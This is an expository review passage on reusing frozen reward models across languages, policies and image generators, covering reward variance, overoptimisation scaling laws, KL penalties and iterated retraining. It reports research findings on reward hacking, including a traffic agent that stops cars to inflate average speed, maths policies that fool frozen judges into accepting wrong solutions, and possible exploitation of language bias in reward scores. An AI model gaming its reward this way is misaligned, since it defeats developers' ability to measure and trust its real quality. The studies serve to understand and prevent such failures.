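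Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026), in *CroCo*, applied a similar method to more languages, using a reward model built on a multilingual base but trained only on English preferences. With one language model as the judge, both trained policies beat their original versions in all 11 languages tested, including Irish, Maltese and Welsh. With a stricter judge, the gains were smaller, and the smaller policy did slightly worse than its original in Danish and English. They argue that DPO needs only a correct ranking of answers within each language.

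Reward models rank responses less reliably outside English. *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) tested reward models on comparisons translated into 23 languages, and every model did worse than on the English originals. Reward models that output a single score, the kind Wu and colleagues used, lost more than 8 points on average, compared with 3 for general language models prompted to act as judges. Among the ten best models of all kinds, accuracy fell by an average of 6.0 points on safety and 2.3 on reasoning.

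Wu and colleagues studied only relatively well-resourced languages. In *RELIC*, Ghosal, Singh and colleagues (2025) tested open reward models on four Indian languages with much less training text. On safety comparisons, a reward model based on Llama 3.1 chose the better answer 62.5 per cent of the time in Odia, 54.3 in Bodo, 47.9 in Manipuri and 43.8 in Santali, where guessing would give 50. For a question in Bodo about how to hotwire a car, it scored an unsafe answer (−2.45) above a safe one (−3.64), although it ranked the same two answers correctly in English and Hindi. Training a policy on such scores could make it less safe. Ghosal and colleagues improved the reward model's judgements without retraining it by adding well-chosen examples from related languages such as Hindi to its input. Accuracy in Santali rose to 67.9 per cent, but they did not train a policy on the improved scores.

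Cultural questions are a further difficulty, because what counts as a good answer may change with the language. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) finds that reward models score these questions inconsistently when the language of the prompt changes. The reward model used in *CroCo* was most consistent in Chinese, probably because of its base model's training data.

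A reward model can also rank answers well within each language and still favour some languages over others. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) scored identical content in 23 languages and found that languages with less training data received higher scores. The rank correlation between a language's share of web text and its average reward was −0.81. On safety prompts, with the same pass mark for all languages, one reward model accepted 23 per cent of English answers and 67 per cent of Ukrainian ones, although it ranked pairs of answers correctly 93 per cent of the time in English and 87 per cent in Ukrainian.

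This bias does no harm while a policy keeps to one language, but a policy that can choose its language might raise its reward by switching. Zhou and colleagues suggest this as a possible form of reward hacking but do not train a policy to test it. Correcting each language's scores by a fixed amount reduced the differences in acceptance by 61 per cent on average. But the correction depends on identifying the language, and a standard tool labelled as English 44 per cent of the prompts that wrapped Hindi content in English.

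## The same reward model with different language models

In Wu and colleagues' cross-lingual experiments, the reward model and the policy shared a base model. But developers who download a published reward model often freeze it and use it to train a language model from another family, or one with a different training history. This saves them from collecting preferences and fitting a reward model themselves. Leike and colleagues had this kind of reuse in mind when they described plugging a new agent into an existing setup.

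Developers can compare published reward models by their accuracy on a benchmark of prompts with answers of known quality. Accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the reward model gives the better answer the higher score. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) explain that developers rely on such scores because training a policy with every candidate reward model costs too much. Researchers give the same reason for robot rewards.

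Training a policy to get higher scores from a reward model should improve its answers if the reward model ranks them correctly. High accuracy on a benchmark doesn't guarantee this for every policy, because the benchmark's answers come from other language models and the reward model may rank the new policy's answers less accurately. Accuracy also ignores the size of the difference between two scores, so a reward model can be perfectly accurate even if it scores good answers only slightly higher than bad ones.

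In 2024, Frick and colleagues found that among the top reward models, those with higher scores on RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, tended to produce worse language models when used for training.

### Seventeen reward models and one starting policy

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a harder benchmark, *RewardBench 2*, and tested how well scores on it predict the results of training. It has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, math and safety. In five of the areas, the reward model has to give its highest score to the one correct answer out of four, so guessing would score 25 per cent.

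For the training test, the researchers used 17 of their own reward models to train one starting policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for language models. This open model has 8 billion parameters and had been through supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. Before PPO, it averaged 54.1 on nine test tasks. A version trained on the same preference data with direct preference optimisation (DPO) averaged 60.3.

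All 17 reward models used the policy's tokenizer, which splits text into the units a model reads. Malik and colleagues say that combining two different tokenizers is complicated to implement. The shared-tokenizer requirement excluded their reward models based on the Qwen family of language models, including the most accurate of their smaller models.

The table's best-of-16 column gives the scores from reranking 16 of the starting policy's answers without further training. That test used a different set of tasks, so its scores are not comparable with those in the last column.

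| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Based on Tulu, data include the Tulu comparisons | 9 | 49.8 to 68.5 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Based on Tulu, with deliberately reversed preferences | 3 | 6.1 to 41.4 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Based on Tulu, other comparisons only | 2 | 65.8 to 67.1 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5 to 72.6 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

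In the first group, a gap of nearly 19 points in benchmark accuracy between reward models made almost no difference to the trained policy. The policy scored 60.2 when trained with the least accurate of the nine reward models and 59.8 with the most accurate. The benchmark was still useful for identifying very bad reward models, since the one that scored 6.1 made the policy much worse than it was at the start.

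The Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores of all 17 but barely improved the policy. The most accurate one, which scored 72.6, raised the policy's average only from 54.1 to 54.5. Malik and colleagues reran the mismatched reward models with a weaker penalty for departing from the starting policy, and the gap remained. The Llama-based reward models also scored high on other benchmarks, so relying on those would have misled developers in the same way.

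The mismatched base models were closely related. Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both start from the pretrained model Llama 3.1 8B and differ only in their later training. The reward model's base did not have to match the policy's starting model exactly, since two of the nine successful reward models were based on a later version of Tulu that had already been through reinforcement learning.

The two reward models in the third row learned only from the Skywork collection, whose prompts differ from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues attribute these models' weaker results to that difference. The answers may also matter, because the Tulu comparisons include answers written by the starting policy.

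These results come from one starting policy and three Llama-based reward models. Malik and colleagues did not run the reverse test, in which a Tulu-based reward model trains a Llama policy, so some other weakness in the Llama-based reward models might explain the results. They advise developers to "take the recipe" of a high-scoring reward model rather than the finished model, which means fitting a new reward model, based on their own policy, to the same preference data. This avoids paying for new human judgements, but it reuses the data rather than the reward model.

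### Reward variance

Even a reward model that ranks every answer correctly can be a poor choice for a particular policy. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain this with a quantity they call reward variance. Let $\pi(y|x)$ be the probability that the policy writes answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $\bar r(x)$ be the average score of its answers. The reward variance is

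$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\left[\left(r(x,y)-\bar r(x)\right)^2\right]$$

Reward variance measures how much a reward model's scores differ across the answers a policy is likely to write. Answers that the policy almost never writes have little effect on it, so the same reward model can have a high variance for one policy and a low variance for another.

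Suppose a policy gives two answers with equal probability, and one reward model scores them 0.9 and 0.1. The average is 0.5 and each score is 0.4 away from it, so the variance is 0.16. A second reward model scores the same answers 0.52 and 0.50, which gives a variance of 0.0001. Both reward models give the better answer the higher score, so they are equally accurate.

Theorem 1 in the paper shows that low variance makes training slow. Let $V$ be the reward variance for the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. The time $t$ needed to raise the average reward by a chosen amount is then at least

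$$t \ge C\,V^{-1/3}$$

where $C$ depends on the size of the rise, the penalty for departing from the starting policy, the maximum length of an answer and the policy's network. The theorem applies to the true reward as well as to the reward model's own score. In the example, $V^{-1/3}$ is about 1.8 for the first reward model and 21.5 for the second. With everything else equal, the minimum time is about 12 times longer.

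The cause is easiest to see in a simplified policy that stores a separate adjustable number for every possible answer. Ignoring the penalty, training changes the number for answer $y$ at the rate

$$\pi(y|x)\left(r(x,y)-\bar r(x)\right)$$

The first reward model raises the better answer's number at a rate of $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$, and the second at a rate of $0.5 \times 0.01 = 0.005$. Training with the second reward model is therefore 40 times slower in this case. The factor of 12 is consistent with this because the theorem only sets a minimum time. To prove the theorem for language models, Razin and colleagues also had to rule out that training starts slowly and then speeds up rapidly.

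Multiplying every score by 40 would restore the gap in this example, but it helps less in practice. Developers estimate the direction of each update from a small sample of answers, and when the variance is low, these estimates may be mostly noise, which multiplying the scores also amplifies. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that rescaling did not change their results.

They also prove that which of two reward models trains a policy faster can depend on the starting policy. Suppose a prompt has two excellent answers, A and B. One reward model gives 1 to A and −1 to everything else, and the other gives 1 to B and −1 to everything else. A policy that sometimes writes A but almost never B learns quickly from the first reward model. With the second, nearly all of its answers score −1, and training can take arbitrarily long. The reverse holds for a policy that sometimes writes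 B but almost never A. The household agent that seldom reached its goal had much the same difficulty.

This proof uses the simplified policy and exact updates, and shows only that such pairs of reward models exist. Razin and colleagues therefore ran experiments to find out how much reward variance matters for real language models.

### Accurate reward models that taught slowly

In the first experiments, Razin and colleagues treated ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, as the true reward. They used its judgements to train five reward models for Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model. They made a sixth by dividing ArmoRM's scores by 1,000 on half of the prompts, which keeps the ranking perfect but gives the answers to each of those prompts almost equal scores.

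The reward models were all scaled so that their scores across all prompts and answers had a variance of about 1. The reward variance is then roughly the share of the overall variation that lies between answers to the same prompt. It was 0.63 for the reward model that had learned entirely from the policy's own answers and 0.11 for the perfectly accurate one. The rest of the variation lies between prompts, which does not help a policy choose between answers.

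The perfectly accurate reward model raised the true reward much more slowly than the others, which ranked only 59 to 66 per cent of the policy's answer pairs correctly. For roughly the first pass through the prompts, a learned reward model could work better than ArmoRM, whose reward variance was 0.26. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned reward models and sometimes fell. Low variance slows learning, but greater accuracy gives some protection against reward hacking.

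Across the six reward models, the correlation between reward variance and the gain in true reward after half a pass through the prompts was 0.83. In three similar experiments, with a smaller policy, different fine-tuning data or a different stand-in for the true reward, it was only 0.26 to 0.41. Reward variance predicted the rise in the reward model's own score more reliably, with correlations between 0.66 and 0.98. This makes sense, because giving answers widely different scores does not raise the true reward if the reward model often prefers the worse answers.

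### Four published reward models and six policies

Razin and colleagues then tested the practice of downloading a reward model by using four published ones to train six policies, again with ArmoRM as the true reward. The table shows the gain in true reward, averaged over three runs, with the reward models' scores on the original RewardBench in the first row for comparison. "Fine-tuned" policies had learned from example answers, and "Instruct" policies are the developer's own instruction-following versions.

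| Starting policy | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (RewardBench score) | 90.9 | 88.4 | 74.5 | 65.4 |
| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-1B Instruct | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Pythia-2.8B, fine-tuned | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuned | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
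| Llama-3.2-3B Instruct | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

Each of the three smaller policies had a different best reward model. RM-Tulu-V2-8B ranked first for the fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and last for the Instruct version of the same network. As in Malik and colleagues' experiments, a different training history was enough to change the result.

Results for the larger policies give less support to the idea that each policy needs its own reward model. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, which had the highest benchmark score, ranked first for all three, although its lead on the Instruct model was no larger than the variation between runs. The ranking also depended on the learning algorithm. When Razin and colleagues switched algorithms, RM-Tulu-V2-8B lost its advantage on the fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, and all four reward models did about equally well.

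Reward variance does not explain every reversal. On Pythia-1B, the two GRM reward models ranked the policy's answers with the same accuracy, 70.0 per cent, but GRM-Gemma-2-2B produced the larger gain despite its lower variance (0.41 against 0.53). The theorem rules out fast learning when the variance is very low, but it doesn't determine which of two moderate values is better. Accuracy averaged over all pairs also may not reveal the errors that matter most in training.

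### Wrong scores and scores that are too close

A reward model can fail with a new policy because it misjudges that policy's answers, as RM-Gemma-2B did with Pythia-1B. It had the highest reward variance of the four reward models, and the score it gave rose the most, by 0.474. But it ranked only 63.9 per cent of the policy's answer pairs correctly, and the true reward rose by 0.108, the smallest gain. This is a failure of premise 4, that the reward model stays right on whatever the new policy does.

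A reward model can also rank the answers correctly but give them nearly equal scores, as the perfectly accurate one did in the Pythia-2.8B experiment. Premise 4 then holds, and the problem is with premise 3, that developers can train the new policy at acceptable cost. Longer training may help in this case, but it can make the policy worse when the reward model misjudges answers.

Developers can check for both problems before training. They can compute the reward variance without human judgements by sampling answers from the starting policy. Razin and colleagues sampled ten answers to each of 500 prompts. Measuring accuracy does require human judgements, and a benchmark's ready-made answers are a poor substitute for the policy's own. In the Pythia-2.8B experiment, the reward model trained without any of the policy's answers was the most accurate of the five on the ready-made answers and the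 least accurate on the policy's own. Neither check covers answers that the policy will write only after training has changed it.

The failure of the Llama-based reward models in Malik and colleagues' experiments is harder to classify. In the best-of-16 test, they chose among the starting policy's answers better than all the other reward models, so they did not misjudge that policy at the outset. That test depends only on which answer scores highest, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. Scores that were too close together would therefore explain why the Llama-based reward models chose answers well but did badly in PPO.

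The same pattern would appear if the reward models scored answers less accurately once training had changed the policy. Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each set of runs, which counts somewhat against this explanation, because a policy's early gains should have shown up even if it later got worse. Reward variance for these pairs would help settle the question, but they do not report it.

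A preference for familiar text may also have contributed. Malik and colleagues had reward models score answers from eight language models to 977 prompts, and each family of reward models tended to give slightly higher scores to answers from its own base model or close relatives. A Llama-based reward model might therefore reward a Tulu policy for sounding more like Llama, even if its answers did not improve.

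### Scoring answers against a reference

*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces POLAR (Policy Discriminative Learning), a method designed to produce a reward model that works with many policies. POLAR scores an answer by how close it is to a reference answer, instead of giving it an absolute grade.

POLAR's reward model first learns to recognise whether two answers come from the same language model. Each training example has a prompt $x$, two answers $a_1$ and $a_2$ from one model, and an answer $b$ from another. The loss is

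$$-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(r(x,a_1,a_2)-r(x,a_1,b)\right)}}$$

which is low when $a_2$ scores as closer to $a_1$ than $b$ does. This stage needs no human judgements, so developers can generate as much data as they can afford. In a second, smaller stage, people rank three answers to a prompt. The best answer becomes the reference, and the reward model learns to score the second-best as closer to it than the worst. When POLAR later trains a policy, each training prompt comes with a reference answer, which a person or a strong language model can write.

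Dou and colleagues used POLAR and five ordinary reward models to train the same four policies with PPO. The table gives average scores on 20 benchmarks.

| Policy | Before | InternLM2 7B | InternLM2 20B | Skywork 8B | Skywork 27B | WorldPM 72B | POLAR 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM3-8B | 56.5 | 57.8 | 58.1 | 57.9 | 58.3 | 60.5 | 63.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.4 | 48.1 | 47.7 | 49.2 | 49.4 | 49.6 | 56.3 |
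| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.0 | 55.0 | 56.2 | 57.0 | 57.8 | 58.8 | 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64.5 | 64.3 | 65.3 | 66.1 | 66.6 | 67.2 | 70.5 |

The ordinary reward models raised the average in 18 of 20 combinations, most of which crossed model families. They also ranked in nearly the same order for every policy, unlike in Razin and colleagues' experiments with small models. This is good evidence that a published reward model can help a policy it was not designed for. It does not contradict Malik and colleagues, whose mismatched reward models also produced small gains. Those gains were disappointing compared with the gains from well-matched reward models, but Dou and colleagues did not train a matched reward model for each policy, so their results lack that comparison.

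The averages also hide some drops in individual scores. Training with the smaller InternLM2 reward model raised InternLM3's coding score from 74.4 to 78.6 but lowered Llama's from 70.7 to 59.2, and both Qwen models' scores also fell. These results fit the idea that reward models work best with language models from their own family. The Skywork 8B results do not, because that reward model is based on Llama 3.1 but improved the Llama policy's average only about as much as the others'.

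POLAR's 7-billion-parameter reward model improved all four policies by 6 to 9 points, compared with 2 to 4 points for the best ordinary reward model. The comparison favours POLAR, because the ordinary reward models received no reference answers during training. Dou and colleagues measured how much the references contributed on InternLM3. An ordinary reward model trained on the same human rankings brought the policy to 59.7. Adding references raised this to 60.8, and adding the first training stage raised it to 63.2. Fine-tuning the policy directly on the reference answers left it at 56.4, so the references helped little without a reward model to compare answers with them.

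Reusing POLAR therefore differs from reusing a bowl detector. Much of the information about what counts as success is in the reference answers, and the reward model measures how far an answer is from them, as XIRL's measures distance from finished scenes. Developers can apply the same frozen model to a new goal by changing the references, but they need a good reference for every training prompt.

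The experiments give another reason not to choose a reward model by accuracy alone. POLAR's reward models with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters predicted human preferences about equally well, but Llama-3.1-8B averaged 52.7 when trained with the smaller one and 56.3 when trained with the larger.

### From one image generator to a larger one

In image generation, the reward model and the new policy can share an internal format. Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes it step by step. It works on a compressed version of the image, called a latent, which a separate decoder turns into pixels at the end. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, built a reward model on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium that scores latents directly, and trained it on about 800,000 comparisons between images. Skipping the decoder reduces the computing resources needed to train the policy,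 and peak memory use was about half that with a leading reward model that takes pixels as input.

Liu and colleagues then used this reward model to train the larger Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, which uses a compatible latent format. Their method works backward from the score through the reward model and the generator's final steps to find changes that would raise the score. The predicted reward rose steadily. Scores from PickScore, a separate model of human preferences that was not used in training, rose too, so the smaller model's reward was useful for improving a larger one.

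The evidence is limited to training curves for one pair of closely related generators. PickScore is a learned reward model, so a higher score doesn't prove that people would prefer the new images. Liu and colleagues also did not compare the result with that from a reward model based on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, which would show how much performance the transfer lost.

They do not claim that the reward model would work with a generator that uses a different latent format. They applied the same method to three other generators but trained a new reward model for each. The four reward models predicted human preferences with similar accuracy, between 69.9 and 71.6 per cent. As with Malik and colleagues' advice on language models, the training method transferred more widely than the trained reward model.

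Sharing a latent format does not prevent reward hacking either. In long training runs, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the network the reward model was based on, began adding people the prompts did not mention and drifting towards an anime style. PickScore stopped rising and sometimes fell.

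## How far a fixed reward model can be optimised before true quality falls

Stable Diffusion's images drifted from their prompts only in long training runs, so a developer who reuses a reward model needs to know when to stop training. The reward model's score is a poor guide because it usually keeps rising after true quality starts to fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured where this turning point lies for language models and fitted a formula to it.

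### A formula for the rise and fall

Finding the turning point requires measuring quality at many stages of training, which would be expensive with human judges. Gao and colleagues replaced the judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold reward model. They used it to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They froze each smaller model, optimised a policy against it, and tracked the score the gold model gave the policy's answers. Because the experiment treats this score as the true reward, it leaves out any difference between what human judges choose and what people actually want.

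The formula depends on how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from its starting point $\pi_0$, measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence is the logarithm of how much more probable training has made an answer, averaged over the answers the trained policy gives. It is 0 before training and about 0.7 if every answer has become twice as probable. A KL divergence of 20 means that a typical answer has become about 500 million times as probable. In a 200-word answer, this amounts to making each word only about 10 per cent more probable.

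Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence. Under reinforcement learning, the average true reward, measured from its starting value, follows

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data. The true reward peaks where the slope, $\alpha - \beta - \beta\log d$, reaches zero. With the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, this happens at $\log d = 1.5$, which is a KL divergence of about 20. The gain has vanished by $\log d = \alpha/\beta = 2.5$, a KL divergence of about 148.

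Small changes in $\beta$ move the turning point a long way, as the table shows for $\alpha = 1$.

| $\beta$ | KL at the peak | True reward at the peak | KL where the gain has vanished | True reward at KL 106 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 106 | 3.09 | 786 | 3.09 |
| 0.4 | 20 | 1.79 | 148 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 1.36 | 55 | −1.72 |

A developer might find that stopping at 106 is ideal in one project and use the same limit in the next. If $\beta$ is 0.4 in the second project, the policy achieves less than half of the possible gain. If $\beta$ is 0.5, the policy ends up worse than it started.

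In Gao and colleagues' experiments, $\beta$ fell smoothly as the reward models grew while $\alpha$ barely changed, so larger reward models tolerated more optimisation. The formula for picking the best of $n$ answers, $d(\alpha - \beta d)$, differs from the one for reinforcement learning. Its KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 3.2 for the best of 64. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning needs a much larger KL divergence to produce the same rise or fall in true quality, so a limit found by picking the best of $n$ does not apply to it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement learning formula also describes methods that train no separate reward model, with GPT-4's judgements as the true reward.

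Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true quality mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the reward model may go on favouring length after extra length has stopped helping. Random errors in the reward model cannot explain the fall. Suppose the errors are independent of true quality, both follow a bell curve, and the errors have a quarter of the variance of true quality. An answer that scores 1 point above average is then, on average, $1/(1+0.25) = 0.8$ points better. The score overstates the gain, but answers with higher scores are still better on average.

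The turning point also depends on how much preference data the reward model had. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, put the amount of data into the formula. If the reward model learned from $M$ comparisons and developers allow a KL divergence of $K$, the largest possible gain in true reward is roughly proportional to

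$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

Once $K$ is larger than $\log M$, further optimisation cannot help, because the comparisons do not contain enough information to identify better answers. Collecting a hundred times as many comparisons raises this limit by only $\log 100$, or about 4.6.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with 600 to 300,000 comparisons. It closely fitted the best attainable gain, although a plain logarithm of $M$ fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model. They reranked or reweighted a fixed policy's answers and did not train new policies by reinforcement learning. The full formula also depends on how much comparisons on one prompt reveal about other prompts, which a developer who downloads a reward model is unlikely to know.

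### Do stronger policies exploit a fixed reward more?

Developers often want to reuse a reward model on a more capable policy. Gao and colleagues optimised policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same reward models. The true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between the reward model's score and the true reward was nearly the same. The larger policy gained less because it started higher, but it did not exploit the reward model more. They had expected the larger policy to peak earlier, and they caution that they tried only two sizes.

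In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine slightly wrong reward functions for simulations of traffic, a pandemic and glucose monitoring, and for the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents of different sizes on these rewards. The largest networks had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest. For five of the nine rewards, optimising the flawed reward lowered the true one, and more capable agents generally did worse.

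The drop was sudden for four rewards. In one traffic simulation, the agent controls cars that must merge onto a motorway, and the flawed reward is average speed instead of average journey time. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slows the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road. The many cars already on the motorway then kept their speed, so the average rose even though the stopped cars made no progress. The results for smaller networks showed no sign of this change.

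More capable agents did not always do worse on the true reward. In Riverraid, one flawed reward encouraged agents to survive without shooting, but larger agents generally flew better and earned a higher true score. In most cases the flawed and true rewards were strongly and positively correlated, even in the behaviour of agents that exploited the difference between them, so a strong correlation did not guarantee safety.

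The two studies differ in ways that could explain their results. Pan and colleagues deliberately hand-wrote rewards that measured the wrong thing, and only the larger networks found the strategies that exploited them. Gao and colleagues used learned reward models and compared two pretrained language models, one five times the size of the other. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) compares these findings and notes that parameter count alone is an ambiguous measure of capability.

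*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) proves that if one set of possible policies contains another, the worst exploitation in the larger set is at least as bad as in the smaller one. But training may never find the worst policy, so the result does not show that larger networks will exploit a reward more in practice.

More recent experiments with language models suggest that how far a policy can be optimised before true quality falls depends on the reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing policies on the choices of frozen language models that judged which of two stories was better. A judge with 32 billion parameters supplied the true reward. When the frozen judges reasoned before choosing, the 8-billion-parameter policy reached its best quality near step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter policy near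 step 320. Smaller policies peaked later still. When the frozen judges answered immediately, larger policies simply wrote better stories.

The judges that reasoned were more accurate on a fixed set of stories, yet they usually trained worse policies. Part of this difference may come from the test, because the 32-billion-parameter judge that scored the policies also answers without reasoning. It may share some errors with the non-reasoning judges, which would inflate their policies' scores. A follow-up with another judge was inconclusive.

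Mathematics problems avoid this difficulty because a program can check the answers. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics, using frozen judges that received each solution but not the correct answer. The table shows how thoroughly each policy fooled its judge. A value of 0 means the judge accepted wrong solutions no more often than at the start, and 1 means it accepted every wrong solution.

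| Judge | 0.5-billion policy | 1.5-billion policy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.37 | 0.41 |

The choice of judge mattered far more than the size of the policy, though the policies differed in size only threefold. No judge raised average accuracy on new problems by more than 4 percentage points at any stage of training, while using correctness itself as the reward raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 points. The weakest judge eventually accepted every answer from the smaller policy, whose accuracy had fallen from 33 to 9 per cent. Even the strongest judge could miss a simple error, such as one in a fluent solution that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

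A stronger policy can exploit a reused reward model earlier than a weaker one, or in a way that weaker policies never discover, though it does not always exploit the model more. A stopping point found with a weaker policy can therefore be badly wrong for a stronger one. In Raychev and colleagues' experiment, the 8-billion-parameter policy began to decline long before the 4-billion-parameter policy reached its best step.

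### Limits on KL and early stopping

The usual safeguard is a penalty on the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, like the one in Wu and colleagues' cross-lingual experiments. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty made the policy settle closer to its starting point but did not improve the true reward at any given divergence, so it had the same effect as stopping early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

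A KL limit can also fail completely if the reward model makes rare but enormous errors. Suppose the policy raises the probability of one answer from one in a billion to 1 per cent. If its other answers keep their relative frequencies, the KL divergence is only about 0.15. If the reward model overrates this answer by 1,000 points, the average score rises by 10, although 99 per cent of the answers are no better than before. If the errors instead follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a one-in-a-billion error is only about 6 points, and the same change in the policy adds 0.06 to the average score.

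Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when a reward model's large errors are common enough (a heavy-tailed distribution), some policies can reach an arbitrarily high score under a KL penalty while being no more useful than the starting policy. When large errors are rare enough, loosening the penalty can make the policy more useful. Large errors seemed rare enough in the reward models they measured, but they warn that this may not be true of future ones.

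Early stopping requires a measure of true quality that does not come from the reward model. Developers can ask people to judge samples of the policy's answers at intervals. This costs much less than collecting a new preference dataset, but it reduces the saving from reuse. The intervals need to be short, because a sudden change like the one on the motorway could happen between two checks.

Pan and colleagues tried to detect such changes without using the true reward. Their detectors measured how much an agent's choices differed from those of a smaller agent that people had checked and found acceptable. Each detector worked well on some tasks but scored below 60 per cent on at least one, and guessing would score 50.

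### Retraining the reward model on new outputs

Developers can also stop treating the reward model as fixed and retrain it as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If developers cover the distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds and train a new reward model for each, the final true reward is

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k)$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, a single frozen reward model leaves no gain at a KL divergence of 148. Four rounds would give a gain of about 6.8, assuming that every round works as well as the first and that the distances add.

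Retraining the reward model as the policy changed reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025). The researchers ran four rounds with a small policy of 410 million parameters and used a larger reward model in place of human judges. In each round, the latest policy wrote new answers, the larger model compared them, and the researchers trained a new reward model on those comparisons and optimised a policy against it. With the first reward model, the true reward collapsed beyond a KL divergence of about 200. By the fourth round it stayed positive at that divergence, but most methods improved little after the third round.

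Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked best. Training on only the newest comparisons worked less well, and with the smaller reward models, averaging the models from different rounds did not make up the difference. This fits McKinney and colleagues' explanation for the failures in HalfCheetah, because the combined data include both the poor answers of early policies and the better answers of later ones.

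Wolf and colleagues also got their best results by discarding the trained policy after each round and restarting from the original fine-tuned model. Policies that continued from the previous round often could not recover once they had overoptimised. Restarting reuses the reward model, since each fresh policy trains on a frozen reward model that learned from other policies' answers. A reward model trained on varied enough data can therefore train a new policy well, at least when that policy starts from the same fine-tuned model.

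New comparisons cost money, so Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, retrain the reward model on the old ones. They give more weight to comparisons between answers that the current policy $\pi$ is more likely to write. For a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, the weight is

$$w = \frac{\pi(y_c|x)\,\pi(y_r|x)}{\pi_0(y_c|x)\,\pi_0(y_r|x)}$$

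where $\pi_0$ is the policy that wrote the answers. If that policy wrote an answer rarely but the current one writes it often, the comparison counts for more. In principle this makes the reward model most accurate where the policy now is. The correction cannot help with behaviour that the old comparisons do not cover at all.

Ackermann and colleagues alternated between retraining the reward model and optimising the policy, using a separate reward model as the true reward. After three stages on a summarisation task, four policies had win rates against the reference answers 9 to 28 percentage points higher than with ordinary training on a fixed reward model. On a chatbot task, the improvement was about 3 points for both policies tested.

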